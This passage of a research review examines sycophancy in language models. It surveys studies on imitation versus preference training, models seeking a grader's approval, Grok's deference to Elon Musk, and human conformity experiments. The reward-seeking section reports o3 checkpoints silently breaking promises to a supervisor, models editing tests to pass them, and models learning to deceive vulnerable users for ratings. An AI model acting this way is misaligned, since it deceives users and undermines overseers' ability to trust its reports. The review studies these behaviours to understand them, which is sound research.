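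The approval-seeking and positive-emotion directions overlapped heavily, however. Once the overlap was removed, the approval-seeking direction no longer raised sycophancy. The post describes this as a reversal, but in Qwen the rate ended at about 18%, barely below where it started. It is safer to conclude that this method found no separate effect of approval-seeking. That is evidence against a hidden wish for approval as the cause, but approval training could still have attached agreement to a cheerful tone.

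*Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) found that an emotion's intensity (arousal) controlled agreement with users' opinions more consistently than its pleasantness (valence) did. Fear is intense, so it may still play some part. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) argues that the emotion patterns in Claude change its output without reorganising attention, decision speed and motivation as emotions do in animals. If that is right, even a model with an active fear pattern would lack the motive that tenure is meant to remove.

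Assigning a character affects sycophancy much more in some models than in others. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) had 13 open models play more and less agreeable characters. Agreeable characters made Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B noticeably more sycophantic, but had much less effect on Granite 3.3 2B and GPT-OSS 20B. Some models were less sycophantic when playing any explicit character than with a generic prompt. A general link between niceness and agreement in human text can't alone explain these differences.

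### Sycophancy before approval training

If assistants learn sycophancy by imitation, it should appear before anyone trains them on preferences. Yao and colleagues' base models did shift towards claims in the prompt, but some of that shift didn't depend on anyone endorsing an answer. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" moved the models at least half as far towards B as a professor's statement that B was the answer. Yao and colleagues attribute this to priming, in which mentioning an answer makes it more likely, and priming doesn't require the model to act as a yes-man or imitate a friend.

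Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tracked sycophancy across 741 saved versions of models from 30 lines of development. They showed each version a short moral story, such as one in which someone puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. They wrote the assistant's first verdict themselves, either "wrong" or "acceptable", and then had the user disagree or make a neutral remark. They measured how much more often the model abandoned the verdict after disagreement than after the neutral remark.

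In most model lines, the models already yielded to disagreement before post-training, but they started at different stages. K2-Horizon 3.7B yielded from the first available version. In OLMo-3 7B, disagreement raised the abandonment rate by 24 percentage points at the end of the first stage of training on text. The next stage introduced data that included instructions, and the effect grew to 59 points within 2,000 training steps. In Apertus 8B, the effect stayed low until training on example responses raised it from 10 points to 27. Post-training as a whole increased the effect in some lines and reduced it in others, typically by about 11 points.

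These results suggest that much of the yielding comes from learning from examples. Preference training still strongly influenced which questions a model yielded on. For Tülu-3 8B, Huang and Cai could predict those questions well from the version saved just after preference training, but poorly from a different model built on the same base. Because they planted both verdicts, some of the yielding corrected a bad answer and wasn't sycophancy.

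Social sycophancy fits the imitation account especially well. In the three model families Yang and colleagues studied, it rose by 27 to 35 percentage points between the base model and the end of training on example responses. Preference training then changed it by 4 points at most. Yang and colleagues also scored the training data with an internal measure of sycophancy, and the highest-scoring sets tended to involve personas, named individuals and words such as "pleased", "glad" and "fun". A model could learn from such text to play someone who is always agreeable, though a high score doesn't prove that these examples caused the behaviour.

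There is also evidence on the other side. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) found that hints and other misleading cues generally swayed base models much less than post-trained ones. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) used 11 kinds of objection to challenge OLMo-3 7B on 1,000 questions it had answered correctly. The model gave up its answer 12% of the time before preference training and 32% afterwards. Yang and colleagues had found a rise of only 3 points at the same stage, but they used open-ended questions and a different series of rebuttals.

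The preference data contained no obvious examples of reward for agreement, although this result seems at first to support that explanation. Only 11 of roughly 260,000 examples involved a user correcting a fact, and in those the user was typically asking for a legitimate update. For almost half the data, the developers had labelled every answer from a large model, Qwen3-32B, as better than the answer from a tiny one, Qwen3-0.6B. The large model was also 22.5 times as likely to give in to objections. When Blank and colleagues trained a new model on this half alone, it gave in 35% of the time, compared with 0.6% when they swapped the labels so that the tiny model's answers counted as better.

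Training on preferences can produce a yes-man even when nobody has expressed a preference for agreement. The developers selected for the general quality of the large model, Qwen3-32B, and got its deference as well, much as a firm that promotes only its most experienced staff also gets the habits they learned from experience. Qwen3-32B may have acquired its deference partly from earlier approval training. Screening the data for flattery is unlikely to solve this problem. Blank and colleagues removed up to 60,000 of the examples that seemed most responsible, and it made little difference.

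## Whose approval an AI assistant learns to seek

An office yes-man usually has one boss to please, whereas an AI assistant could learn to seek approval from several parties. The user it flatters may have no control over its rewards.

### Who can reward a model

The people and programs around an assistant differ in whether they can supply the scores that shape it in training.

| Candidate | What they can do | When it matters |
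|---|---|---|
| User in the chat | Rate an answer, for example with a thumbs-up | Only if the developer trains on those ratings, and then only for later versions |
| Paid rater | Choose between answers | When the developer collects comparisons, usually before release |
| Reward model or automatic grader | Score each new answer | Throughout reinforcement learning |
| Business deploying the assistant | Write instructions for it, or switch to a competitor | After release, and without changing the model unless the business also retrains it |
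| Developer | Choose the raters, the graders and the version to release | At every stage |

When a user writes "brilliant, thanks", the compliment affects the rest of the conversation because the model reads it, but it doesn't change the model's parameters. A thumbs-up doesn't change them either unless the developer uses it in training. If the developer never does, the user has no way to reward the model. Assistants flatter such users anyway, probably because they were trained on paid raters' judgments of answers to similar prompts and kept the resulting habits after the rewards stopped.

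A model can also have more than one grader at once. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a blog post about how training shapes what AI systems pursue, describes a coding agent, a model that does programming tasks in several steps. Its reward is the number of tests its code passes plus a reward model's score. Paid raters influence this agent only through the reward model, and the person who asked for the code may not influence it at all.

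### When users do the grading

Developers who train an assistant directly on user feedback can give users the power that a boss has over a yes-man. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tried this with simulated users in settings that resembled practical uses of assistants. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users for better ratings. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

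An experiment with simulated users shows that a model can learn to flatter selectively when the people it advises also rate its answers, much like a courtier who knows which patrons enjoy flattery. This behavior is hard to catch. If 2% of users are vulnerable, an auditor who reads 50 randomly chosen conversations has a 36% chance of finding none with a vulnerable user. Because the users were simulated, the experiment doesn't show how often real ratings have had this effect. Taking users' ratings out of training would remove the incentive to flatter them, though the model would still have some other grader to please.

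### Changing what a model believes about its grader

It is usually hard to tell whether a model is serving the user or the grader, because when the grader rewards what the user wants, serving either one produces the same answers. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separates the two by changing what models believe about their graders. The paper calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

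Reward-seeking is different from reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by doing something its designers didn't intend. A model that could cheat on a test but refrains because the grader might notice is seeking reward without hacking it. In *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, Højmark's co-author Meinke (2026) sometimes prefers to call reward-seeking "grader-sycophancy", because the model may be trying to please any overseer it imagines, not just the process that trained it.

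Some models write about their graders in the reasoning they produce before acting. In one example from Højmark and colleagues, the user asked for an odd number, but accompanying data showed that the grader rewarded even ones, and the model explicitly set the user's request aside. On tests designed to elicit such behaviour, two versions of OpenAI's o3 reasoned about graders in 30–32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. Schoen, another co-author, wrote in a forum comment that the grader in this reasoning doesn't seem to be any human authority, and that in coding tasks models search for a literal grading program.

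Written reasoning is weak evidence about motives, however, because a model can act on a belief without mentioning it. The researchers therefore used a method that relies only on behaviour:

1. They described a fictional world in which OpenAI's automatic code grader prefers one way of writing a piece of code and users prefer another, equally good way. A language model turned each side's preference into about 4,600 documents, including news articles, internal memos and academic papers.
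2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed.
3. They gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and counted how often each copy used a given style.

Suppose one copy of a model writes in a style 70% of the time when the grader likes it and users don't, and another copy does so 30% of the time when users like it and the grader doesn't. The gap in the grader's favour is then 40 percentage points. A model that followed users would have a negative gap.

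The documents never described how AI models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. The researchers kept the preferences out of the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve them or recognise a test. In one such case, a model reasoned that it should choose what users wanted because graders would reward that. Deference to users can therefore be another way of seeking the grader's approval.

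Teaching opposite beliefs also keeps a model from assuming that one party shares another's preference. In early experiments, the researchers taught each copy only one party's preference. A model deliberately trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that European Union law favoured a certain coding style, concluded that the leadership must favour it too, and adopted it. Similarly, a model that learns only what the grader likes could infer that users like the same thing, and follow the grader in order to help them.

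To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. In most comparisons, the method correctly identified whom the version had been trained to please. It failed for the version trained to please users, which slightly favoured the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. The researchers give several possible reasons, including that the original model already favoured the grader and that this version had learned its intended preference least well.

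### Breaking a promise for the grader

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four checkpoints of o3 (copies saved at different points in training). These came from a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training, so they were not the o3 that the public used. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided more strongly with the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and fictional EU laws. How strongly they sided with one of these other parties over another changed comparatively little. If later checkpoints had simply learned the documents better, those differences should have grown too.

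Coding style is trivial, so the researchers also tested honesty. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded completing the task by any means and OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The model then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and choose between keeping its promise and completing a coding assignment.

| o3 checkpoint | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded task completion | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
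|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. For coding style, the researchers compared odds instead of percentages, because a rate already near 0% or 100% can't move much further in that direction. Believing that the grader rewarded task completion roughly doubled the early checkpoint's odds of breaking its promise, but multiplied the late checkpoint's odds by about 68.

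The late checkpoint already broke its promise close to 87% of the time before it learned anything from the documents. Believing that the grader rewarded task completion left it about as dishonest as before, while the opposite belief made it keep its promise most of the time. The early checkpoint became more honest under both beliefs, which the researchers suspect is because both sets of documents discussed honesty and promises at length.

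The same pattern appeared when the model had to choose whether to falsify regulatory reports. In one promise-breaking transcript, which the researchers picked as an illustration, the late checkpoint recalled that leadership treated deception as a failure even if the task was done. It then reasoned that the grader ran automatic tests. The checkpoint made the promise and broke it without telling anyone.

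Training models to cheat had a similar effect. Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained a version of gpt-oss-120b that earned rewards by editing the tests it was supposed to pass. On one coding-style choice, the gap in the grader's favour averaged 86 points for this version and 33 for the original. A version of the Kimi K2.5 model with similar training showed a smaller rise, from 2 points to 15. The cheating methods never appeared in the documents, so the models seem to have learned something broader than those methods.

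### How far to trust the result

The rise during o3's training comes from one run of one model family. It was clear on short programming problems and in the promise task, but smaller and less certain on two of the other main sets of tasks. Most of the tasks were short and simple. The comparison covered only a few possible authorities, so something else, such as OpenAI's published rules for its models, might have influenced the model more than the grader did. Training a model on thousands of fictional documents could also have changed it in ways the researchers didn't intend.

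The most direct challenge is a failed replication. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the approach to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may not have produced reward-seeking, or the documents may not have changed its beliefs effectively. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a null result on a new model would be ambiguous, because they needed many attempts to get the method working. Still, the result is difficult to reconcile with Meinke's view that models now become reward-seeking "pretty convergently," at least until someone explains why the effect did not appear.

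Some evidence comes from other companies' models. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that early training snapshots of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check and adjusted their output to match. A monitor of the model's internal activity found signs of unstated grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes. Suppressing Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward during training. This suggests that the representation helped it score well, but doesn't show that the released model prioritises the grader over its users.

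### Why varied training might favour the grader

Training can reward grader-seeking without anyone intending it to. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates the mechanism with a simple program that chooses among a fixed list of actions. Only an action's quality affected its reward, but actions could also have an irrelevant trait. The trait became more common when it tended to accompany high quality and rarer when it tended to accompany low quality. If no action had the trait at the start, training couldn't create it. The paper describes these changes with the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which relies on a covariance, much like Shapira and colleagues' formula for agreement.

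A habit of thinking about the grader could spread in this way if it often accompanies high-scoring work. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a way to measure such pressures. Its framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training will favour strategies that work across many kinds of task, such as seeking reward.

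Suppose a model gets 10,000 practice attempts. If developers divide them evenly among 10 kinds of task, the model gets 1,000 attempts to practice a trick that works on only one kind. If they divide them among 1,000 kinds, it gets only 10. In either case, it can use all 10,000 attempts to get better at working out what the grader checks. Similarly, an employee who changes department every month has little time to learn each department's work but gets plenty of practice at reading managers.

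*Physics of RL*, an earlier blog post, reached a similar conclusion using a toy mathematical model. Reward-seeking prevailed as the tasks became more varied, provided that it helped on average and carried over to new tasks at least as well as ordinary skills did. The post acknowledges that some of its assumptions are unrealistic, such as the assumption that getting better at a task directly does not improve the model's performance when it reasons about reward.

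One reader objected, it seems rightly, that arithmetic also carries over between tasks and has nothing to do with pleasing a grader. Training on varied tasks favours anything general, which could include a habit of honestly doing what the user asked. Whether it favours reward-seeking over that habit depends on how often reward-seeking scores higher, which depends on how often the grader can be fooled or rewards something users don't want. But even a perfect grader wouldn't penalise a model for caring about its score, because under that grader a competent reward-seeker would give the same answers as an honest assistant.

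### Grok and Elon Musk

If AI assistants court powerful people the way humans do, we might expect them to flatter the owner of the company that made them. Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's company xAI, seemed to flatter him twice in 2025.

In July 2025, users found that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. The data scientist Jeremy Howard asked it about Israel and Palestine, and 54 of the 64 citations in its answer concerned Musk's views, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025). Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced the behaviour on the first attempt. When asked for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict, Grok searched for Musk's posts, wrote that his stance "could provide context, given his influence", and answered "Israel".

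Grok almost certainly consulted Musk's views, but it is less clear that it was trying to please him. The instructions that Willison obtained from Grok were to look for sources representing all sides of a controversy, and they didn't mention Musk. When Willison asked whom "one" should support instead of whom "you" support, Grok ran several searches and wrote a long comparison of the two sides. In another user's test, Grok looked for its own past statements instead of Musk's and answered "Palestine".

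Willison suggests that Grok looked for Musk's opinion when asked for its own because it could identify xAI as its maker and Musk as xAI's owner. xAI gave much the same explanation, adding that the model was trying to align itself with the company. A courtier, by contrast, would presumably defer to Musk however the question was worded. On Willison's account, Grok still defers to its owner, but this can come from ordinary inference about its own identity, without any reward for pleasing him.

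xAI responded by instructing Grok to base its answers on independent analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. The remedy fits the inference explanation, but doesn't prove it, since an instruction can also suppress a habit that came from training.

The second episode, in November, looked more like flattery. Grok claimed that Musk was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and smarter than Albert Einstein, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise*. Many of the posts were later deleted. Musk blamed "adversarial prompting", meaning questions worded to provoke such answers. If that was the whole cause, Grok was giving users the absurd answers they wanted, and Musk's power over Grok played no part. But users had reported that Grok frequently ranked Musk first whatever the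 category, according to The Express Tribune's *Grok AI makes bizarre claims* (2025), so a few trick questions are a less convincing explanation.

An owner can also shape a model without the model learning to seek his approval. The Star's *Elon Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views* (2025) describes Musk's efforts to make Grok challenge what he considers "woke" orthodoxy. A company can do this by choosing training text, instructions and graders, any of which could also give the model a favourable view of the company's owner. None of the reports shows that Musk's approval was part of the reward used to train Grok.

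Researchers could help separate these explanations by telling the same model that someone else owned the company and repeating the questions. If the model then praised the new owner instead, it would be deferring to whoever owns the company. If it still praised Musk, training text or past rewards would be a likelier source of the praise.

### Chat and agentic tasks

In agentic tasks, where a model takes a series of actions and a program often checks the result, the late o3 checkpoint closely fits the prediction that assistants will lean towards whatever their graders reward. It sided with the grader over users and its own developer, and was willing to deceive a supervisor. This result shows that ordinary training for capability can produce a yes-man to the grader, but not how often released assistants behave this way, because Olmo 3 is a counterexample and o3's checkpoints had no safety training.

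In chat, the evidence supports only a weaker version of the prediction. Past graders affect how agreeable an assistant is, and Sharma and colleagues found that some kinds of sycophancy grew during reinforcement learning. But imitation and example responses also account for much of an assistant's agreeableness. Højmark and colleagues didn't test ordinary conversation, but they suggest that a model might rely there on rough habits for satisfying users and reason explicitly about graders only in tasks that resemble its training environments.

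Those habits would make the assistant a rather indiscriminate flatterer. An ambitious deputy saves flattery for people who can help, but an assistant may flatter a user who has no influence over its training. Researchers could hide the answer from the user to test whether the assistant's agreement depends on the user seeing it. To test whether it depends on the grader, they could repeat the opposite-beliefs experiment in chat, teaching one copy of an assistant that its grader rewards correcting mistaken users and the other copy that the grader rewards agreeing with them.

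## Whether models change their judgment or only their answer

Yes-men go along with a view without accepting it. If assistants do the same, a model that abandons a correct answer should still show signs of favouring it, and might give it when the user won't see the response. But if the user's opinion changes the model's judgment, there is no hidden better answer to elicit.

### Conformity in public and in private

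Psychologists have tried to distinguish compliance from acceptance by letting people answer in private. Asch (1956), in *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, asked male college students to say which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The other people in each student's group posed as participants but worked for Asch. On 12 of the 18 comparisons, these accomplices all gave the same wrong answer before the student's turn. The 123 students answered incorrectly on 36.8% of those comparisons, compared with 0.7% for 37 students who judged the lines without hearing anyone else. About a quarter of the 123 never went along with the group's wrong answers.

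Asch then had 14 other students listen to the group but write their own answers down. Their error rate was only 12.5%, so perhaps two-thirds of the conformity depended on having to answer aloud. Some of the rest may also have been compliance, because 13 of the 14 assumed the experimenter would compare their answers with the group's. In interviews, some students who had yielded told Asch they had known the right answer and gone along anyway, while others had decided that the group must be right.

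Deutsch and Gerard (1955) named the two kinds of pressure in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*. Normative influence leads people to meet others' expectations, which tends to produce compliance. Informational influence leads them to treat what others say as evidence about reality, which tends to produce acceptance.

Deutsch and Gerard repeated Asch's experiment with 101 students, using 24 comparisons on which the rest of the group was wrong. Some students sat with three accomplices. Others sat behind partitions, pressed buttons to answer, and watched lights that supposedly showed what the other students had chosen. In one version of this anonymous set-up, Deutsch and Gerard also promised theatre tickets to the five most accurate groups out of twenty.

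| Experiment | How participants answered | Number of participants | Error rate when the others were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asch | Aloud | 123 | 37% |
| Asch | In writing | 14 | 12.5% |
| Deutsch and Gerard | Aloud | 13 | 30% |
| Deutsch and Gerard | Anonymously | 13 | 25% |
| Deutsch and Gerard | Anonymously, with a group prize | 15 | 52% |

Anonymity removed only about a sixth of the conformity in the second experiment. Deutsch and Gerard thought it would have removed more if all the students had realised that nobody could identify their answers. They attributed much of the remaining conformity to informational influence, in which people accept others' answers as evidence rather than to gain approval, much as they might trust a measuring instrument over their own judgment of a line's length.

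Although the prize rewarded accuracy, it doubled the errors, and 7 of the 15 students mentioned feeling an obligation to their group. People can evidently feel pressure to fit in even when their answers are anonymous, so those who still conform in private haven't always changed their minds.

### Users, strangers and textbooks

*Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) points out that few studies of language models have varied whether an answer is public. One exception is *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* by Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026). They argue that a model defers to a user's false claim largely because it revises its answers in response to any information in the conversation, which is usually useful. On this view, factual sycophancy means giving a user's unsupported word too much weight.

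One study tested two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, on multiple-choice questions that each model had already answered correctly. The researchers added a sentence to each question endorsing a plausible wrong answer, and varied who endorsed it. Every source influenced the models' answers. "I believe the answer is B" had more effect than the same claim from an unnamed friend or stranger, but far less than a claim from a professor, a textbook or several sources in agreement. Models also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record of accuracy.

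The researchers next set the user against another source, for example by having a professor endorse one wrong answer and the user a different one. When the models changed their answers, they sided with the more credible source more often than with the user, whereas an office yes-man would presumably side with the boss over a more credible source.

Finally, the researchers varied who would see the answer, telling the model either that the user would see it and could respond, or that only an independent grader would. The user's false claim shifted the models' answers by about the same amount in both cases. To check that the models distinguished the two cases, the researchers asked them who would receive the reply and gave them a side task in which one option earned points only if the user received the reply.

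This is roughly Asch's written condition, but conformity dropped much less among the models than among Asch's students. That result counts against the idea that the models were agreeing to please a user who was watching, but it doesn't show that they had accepted the user's claim.

A student who yields to avoid embarrassment has less reason to yield in a private written answer, but a model made more agreeable by training may agree out of habit, whether or not anyone is watching. The private-grader test can therefore detect agreement that depends on the audience, but it can't distinguish a habit of agreeing from a change of judgment.

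The instructions also made the test less sensitive. In both conditions, Shapira and colleagues told the model that its score depended only on factual correctness, so pleasing the user would not raise the score even when the user could see the answer. A model that mainly tries to satisfy its grader, as some do in agentic tasks, would have had the same incentive in both conditions. The test would be stronger if the model were told in one condition that the user's rating determined its score.

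*A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to separate the two kinds of influence without varying the audience. A model fills in a missing word many times on its own, then again after seeing other participants' answers. If the group moves it towards a word it sometimes chose alone, the influence may be informational. If the group moves it towards a word it never chose alone, the influence is closer to normative. This test is useful but imperfect, because good evidence can also lead someone to an answer they would never have reached alone.

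### Looking for the abandoned answer

Researchers can also look inside a model for signs of the answer it gave up. *When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested seven open models with roughly 7 billion parameters each. When a user stated a wrong belief about a multiple-choice question, the models agreed 63.7% of the time on average.

A language model processes text in a series of layers. Wang and colleagues used the logit lens to estimate which answer the model would give if processing stopped at each layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, the options scored about equally in the early layers. When the prompt contained no opinion, a preference for the correct answer developed from around layer 16. When the user stated a wrong belief, the model never developed a strong preference for the correct answer, and the user's answer was clearly ahead by about layer 19.

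Despite the paper's title, this looks more like acceptance than compliance, since the model had no settled correct answer to override. The researchers also swapped internal activity between prompts with and without the opinion, which reduced sycophancy in one direction and produced it in the other. For Llama, they made the swap at the final layer, where the answer is nearly fixed, so the result is little help in explaining how the preference arose.

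Two of their other findings don't fit the idea that models treat opinions only as evidence. Models deferred to self-described beginners about as often as to self-described experts, and they deferred more to "I believe" than to "they believe". Someone weighing evidence would give more weight to experts, whichever pronoun was used. The newer and larger models that Shapira and colleagues tested did respond to credentials, but those credentials belonged to third parties, not the user, so the two results don't directly conflict.

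Pandey (2026) studied twelve open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and reached the opposite conclusion in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*. In each model, Pandey ranked the attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another, by how differently they responded to true and false statements, and then by how differently they responded to users with right and wrong opinions. The two sets of top-ranked heads overlapped heavily, by 67% in the median model, even though the tests used different questions.

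In Gemma 2 2B, silencing the shared heads raised sycophancy from 28% to 81% but barely changed the model's accuracy at judging isolated statements. Pandey concludes that these models detect the user's error and agree anyway. This fits Vennemeyer and colleagues' earlier finding that genuine and sycophantic agreement look different in a model's middle layers.

Both accounts could be right, because the two studies measured different things. Wang and colleagues tracked which answer the model favoured, while Pandey looked for a signal that the user's claim was false. A model could carry that signal and still favour the user's answer, just as a juror persuaded by a confident expert may still notice a detail that doesn't fit the testimony. If the error signal is one consideration among several, removing it should make a model more agreeable, as Pandey found. But the signal alone doesn't show that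 the model still favours the correct answer.

The prediction that models that yield still keep their old answers internally therefore has only partial support. Whether they do may also depend on the model and the subject. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compared sycophancy about facts with sycophancy about opinions and found that Gemma 3 12B represented the two in a more unified way than Llama 3.1 8B did.

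Even if a released model accepts a false claim, the claim normally stops affecting its answers once the text containing it is no longer in the model's context, whereas a person may believe a false claim for years.

### How much should a user's opinion count?

For someone relying on an assistant, whether the model had good reason to change its mind may matter more than whether it did. A user's opinion often has some value as evidence, so a model that moves towards it isn't necessarily flattering the user.

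Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, try to separate the reasonable part of this shift from the rest. They asked models for the probability of some outcome, such as a negotiation succeeding or an action being immoral. They then asked again, first saying that a named third party expected the outcome, and then that the user did. If a model shifts further towards the user's opinion than towards the third party's, they treat the difference as sycophancy.

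These shifts are in log-odds. Starting from 50%, a shift of 0.08 raises the probability to 52%, and a shift of 0.62 raises it to 65%.

| Model | Shift when a third party holds the opinion | Additional shift when the user holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

Most of GPT-4o mini's shift toward the stated opinion would have happened whoever held it. The small Llama model's answers shifted substantially toward the user's opinion but not toward a third party's. A test that compared only the answers with and without the user's opinion would have missed this difference. The third party isn't a perfect control, because mentioning someone's opinion may hint that the user shares it, and some users know more about their own situation than a stranger would.

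BASIL also checks whether a model's probabilities are consistent. Suppose a model gives a negotiation a 50% chance of success. It is then told that one side has made an early concession, which it rates as 60% likely in negotiations that succeed and 30% likely in those that fail. By Bayes' rule, it should now give success a 67% chance. If it estimates 75%, and then 85% after being told that the user expects success, sycophancy has made it less consistent. If it estimates only 60%, the user's opinion might move it to 66%, which is closer to the correct figure but for the wrong reason.

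Atwell and colleagues found that sycophancy generally increased the error of models that already overreacted to evidence, and often reduced the error of those that underreacted. Their standard for error gives the user's opinion no weight as evidence, so it would also penalise a model for listening to a well-informed user. Because it relies on the probabilities the model states, it can't show whether the model has accepted the user's opinion or is only complying with it.

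### The trade-off with useful updating

If deferring to users and learning from good evidence depend on the same process, reducing one may reduce the other. Shapira and colleagues tested this by adding questions that the models had initially answered wrongly and having the user or a credible source suggest the correct answer. These made up half the questions, and the suggested answers to the other half were wrong.

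Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and the credible source's 27% of the time. Sonnet 5 adopted them 78% and 98% of the time. Opus hardly distinguished the source from the user and turned down nearly three-quarters of the source's suggestions, so it looks far less sycophantic only when the user's suggestions are considered alone. Sonnet distinguished them more clearly, though it was still much too willing to accept the user's suggestions.

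Opus may simply have held its initial answers more firmly, so a comparison between two models can't establish a trade-off. The researchers got better evidence by changing one model at a time, using system prompts that warned against sycophancy towards users and, on open models, direct changes to internal activity. The more an intervention reduced deference to the user, the more it tended to reduce deference to reliable sources (correlation of 0.87 for the frontier models and 0.90 for the open ones).

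They then looked for a shared cause inside Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Using 512 examples in which each model had given in to a user, they estimated which of its weights (the network's adjustable numbers) contributed most to giving in. They left alone the weights that mattered most for ordinary questions and instructions, and set 1,000 of the model's billions of other weights to zero.

Before pruning, Llama gave in to pushback on new questions 85% of the time. Pruning cut this to 49%, while removing 1,000 similar weights at random had no effect. The pruned models scored close to the originals on general tests, but they also responded less to reliable sources, even when those sources were right. The table shows how far each kind of claim moved the models, in log-odds.

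| Claim | Llama before pruning | Llama after | Qwen before pruning | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user's false claim, when the model was right | 5.6 | 3.6 | 16.4 | 9.4 |
| A reliable source's correct claim, when the model was wrong | 6.1 | 2.9 | 24.9 | 18.7 |

Pruning weakened the useful response proportionally more than the harmful one in Llama, but the reverse was true in Qwen. This suggests that how much of the useful response is lost can vary considerably between models.

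The researchers also repeated the selection using only examples in which models followed reliable sources. The weights selected overlapped with the original set by 39% in Llama and 30% in Qwen. Repeating the original selection with fresh examples of sycophancy gave overlaps of 85% and 70%, so sycophancy and following reliable sources depend on some of the same weights, but far from all. Pruning had no consistent effect on social sycophancy or excessively positive feedback, which fits the earlier evidence that agreement and praise are separable.

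The trade-off may be smaller when models have room to reason. Shapira and colleagues' behavioural tests asked only for the letter of an answer. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that when a model couldn't finish its reasoning, sycophancy and self-correction behaved like a single tendency to change the answer, so suppressing one also suppressed the other. When the model had enough room, the two became distinct, and self-correction was the larger effect. But Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, found that interventions during both training and use often improved one at the expense of the other, even when they optimised for both goals together.

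### Consequences for remedies

Letting advisers report privately helps only if they have a better answer that they are reluctant to give. It should therefore do little for a model that has accepted the user's claim or that agrees out of habit. For a model that registers an error and agrees anyway, the closest equivalent to a private report would be reading the error signal directly. Pandey proposes using the signal for monitoring. In two models that Pandey trained to be less sycophantic, it remained about as readable as before, which suggests that training changed how the models used it.

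A user can also ask the question neutrally before giving an opinion. When Deutsch and Gerard had students in the anonymous condition write down their own judgments before seeing anyone else's, average errors fell from 5.9 to 1.4. Answering first won't necessarily protect a model in the same way, since models that capitulate have already given an answer. But the user at least has an independent answer to compare with what the model says later.

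Training a model not to defer can make it stubborn, and many sycophancy tests would not reveal this. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right and a user objects to every answer. The original version abandons 16 correct answers and fixes 12 mistakes. One retrained version abandons 8 correct answers and fixes 6 mistakes, while another also abandons 8 but still fixes 12.

| Version | Correct answers lost | Mistakes fixed | Correct at the end |
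|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16 | 12 | 76 |
| Less willing to change any answer | 8 | 6 | 78 |
| Better at judging when to change | 8 | 12 | 84 |

A test that counts only correct answers that are lost would give the two retrained versions the same score. On harder questions, where the model starts with 50 right, the version that is less willing to change any answer would finish with 60 right, compared with 70 for the original, so the retraining would do more harm than the sycophancy it removed.

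Training a model to be more consistent can also have side effects. Atwell and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B on its own most consistent probability estimates. This largely stopped the model from favouring the user, cutting the additional shift towards the user from 1.16 to 0.12. But it also made the model much easier for others to sway, and its shift towards a third party's opinion rose from about zero to 0.66.

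## Whether users see through flattery from an AI assistant

A yes-man does the most harm to people who take his approval at face value, so it matters whether users see through an assistant's flattery. Seeing through it can mean noticing it, disliking it or resisting it, and a person can do one without the others. A manager may know that a deputy is flattering him, enjoy it anyway and approve the deputy's budget. Another may find the compliments irritating and still become more confident in her plan.

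### Flattery between people

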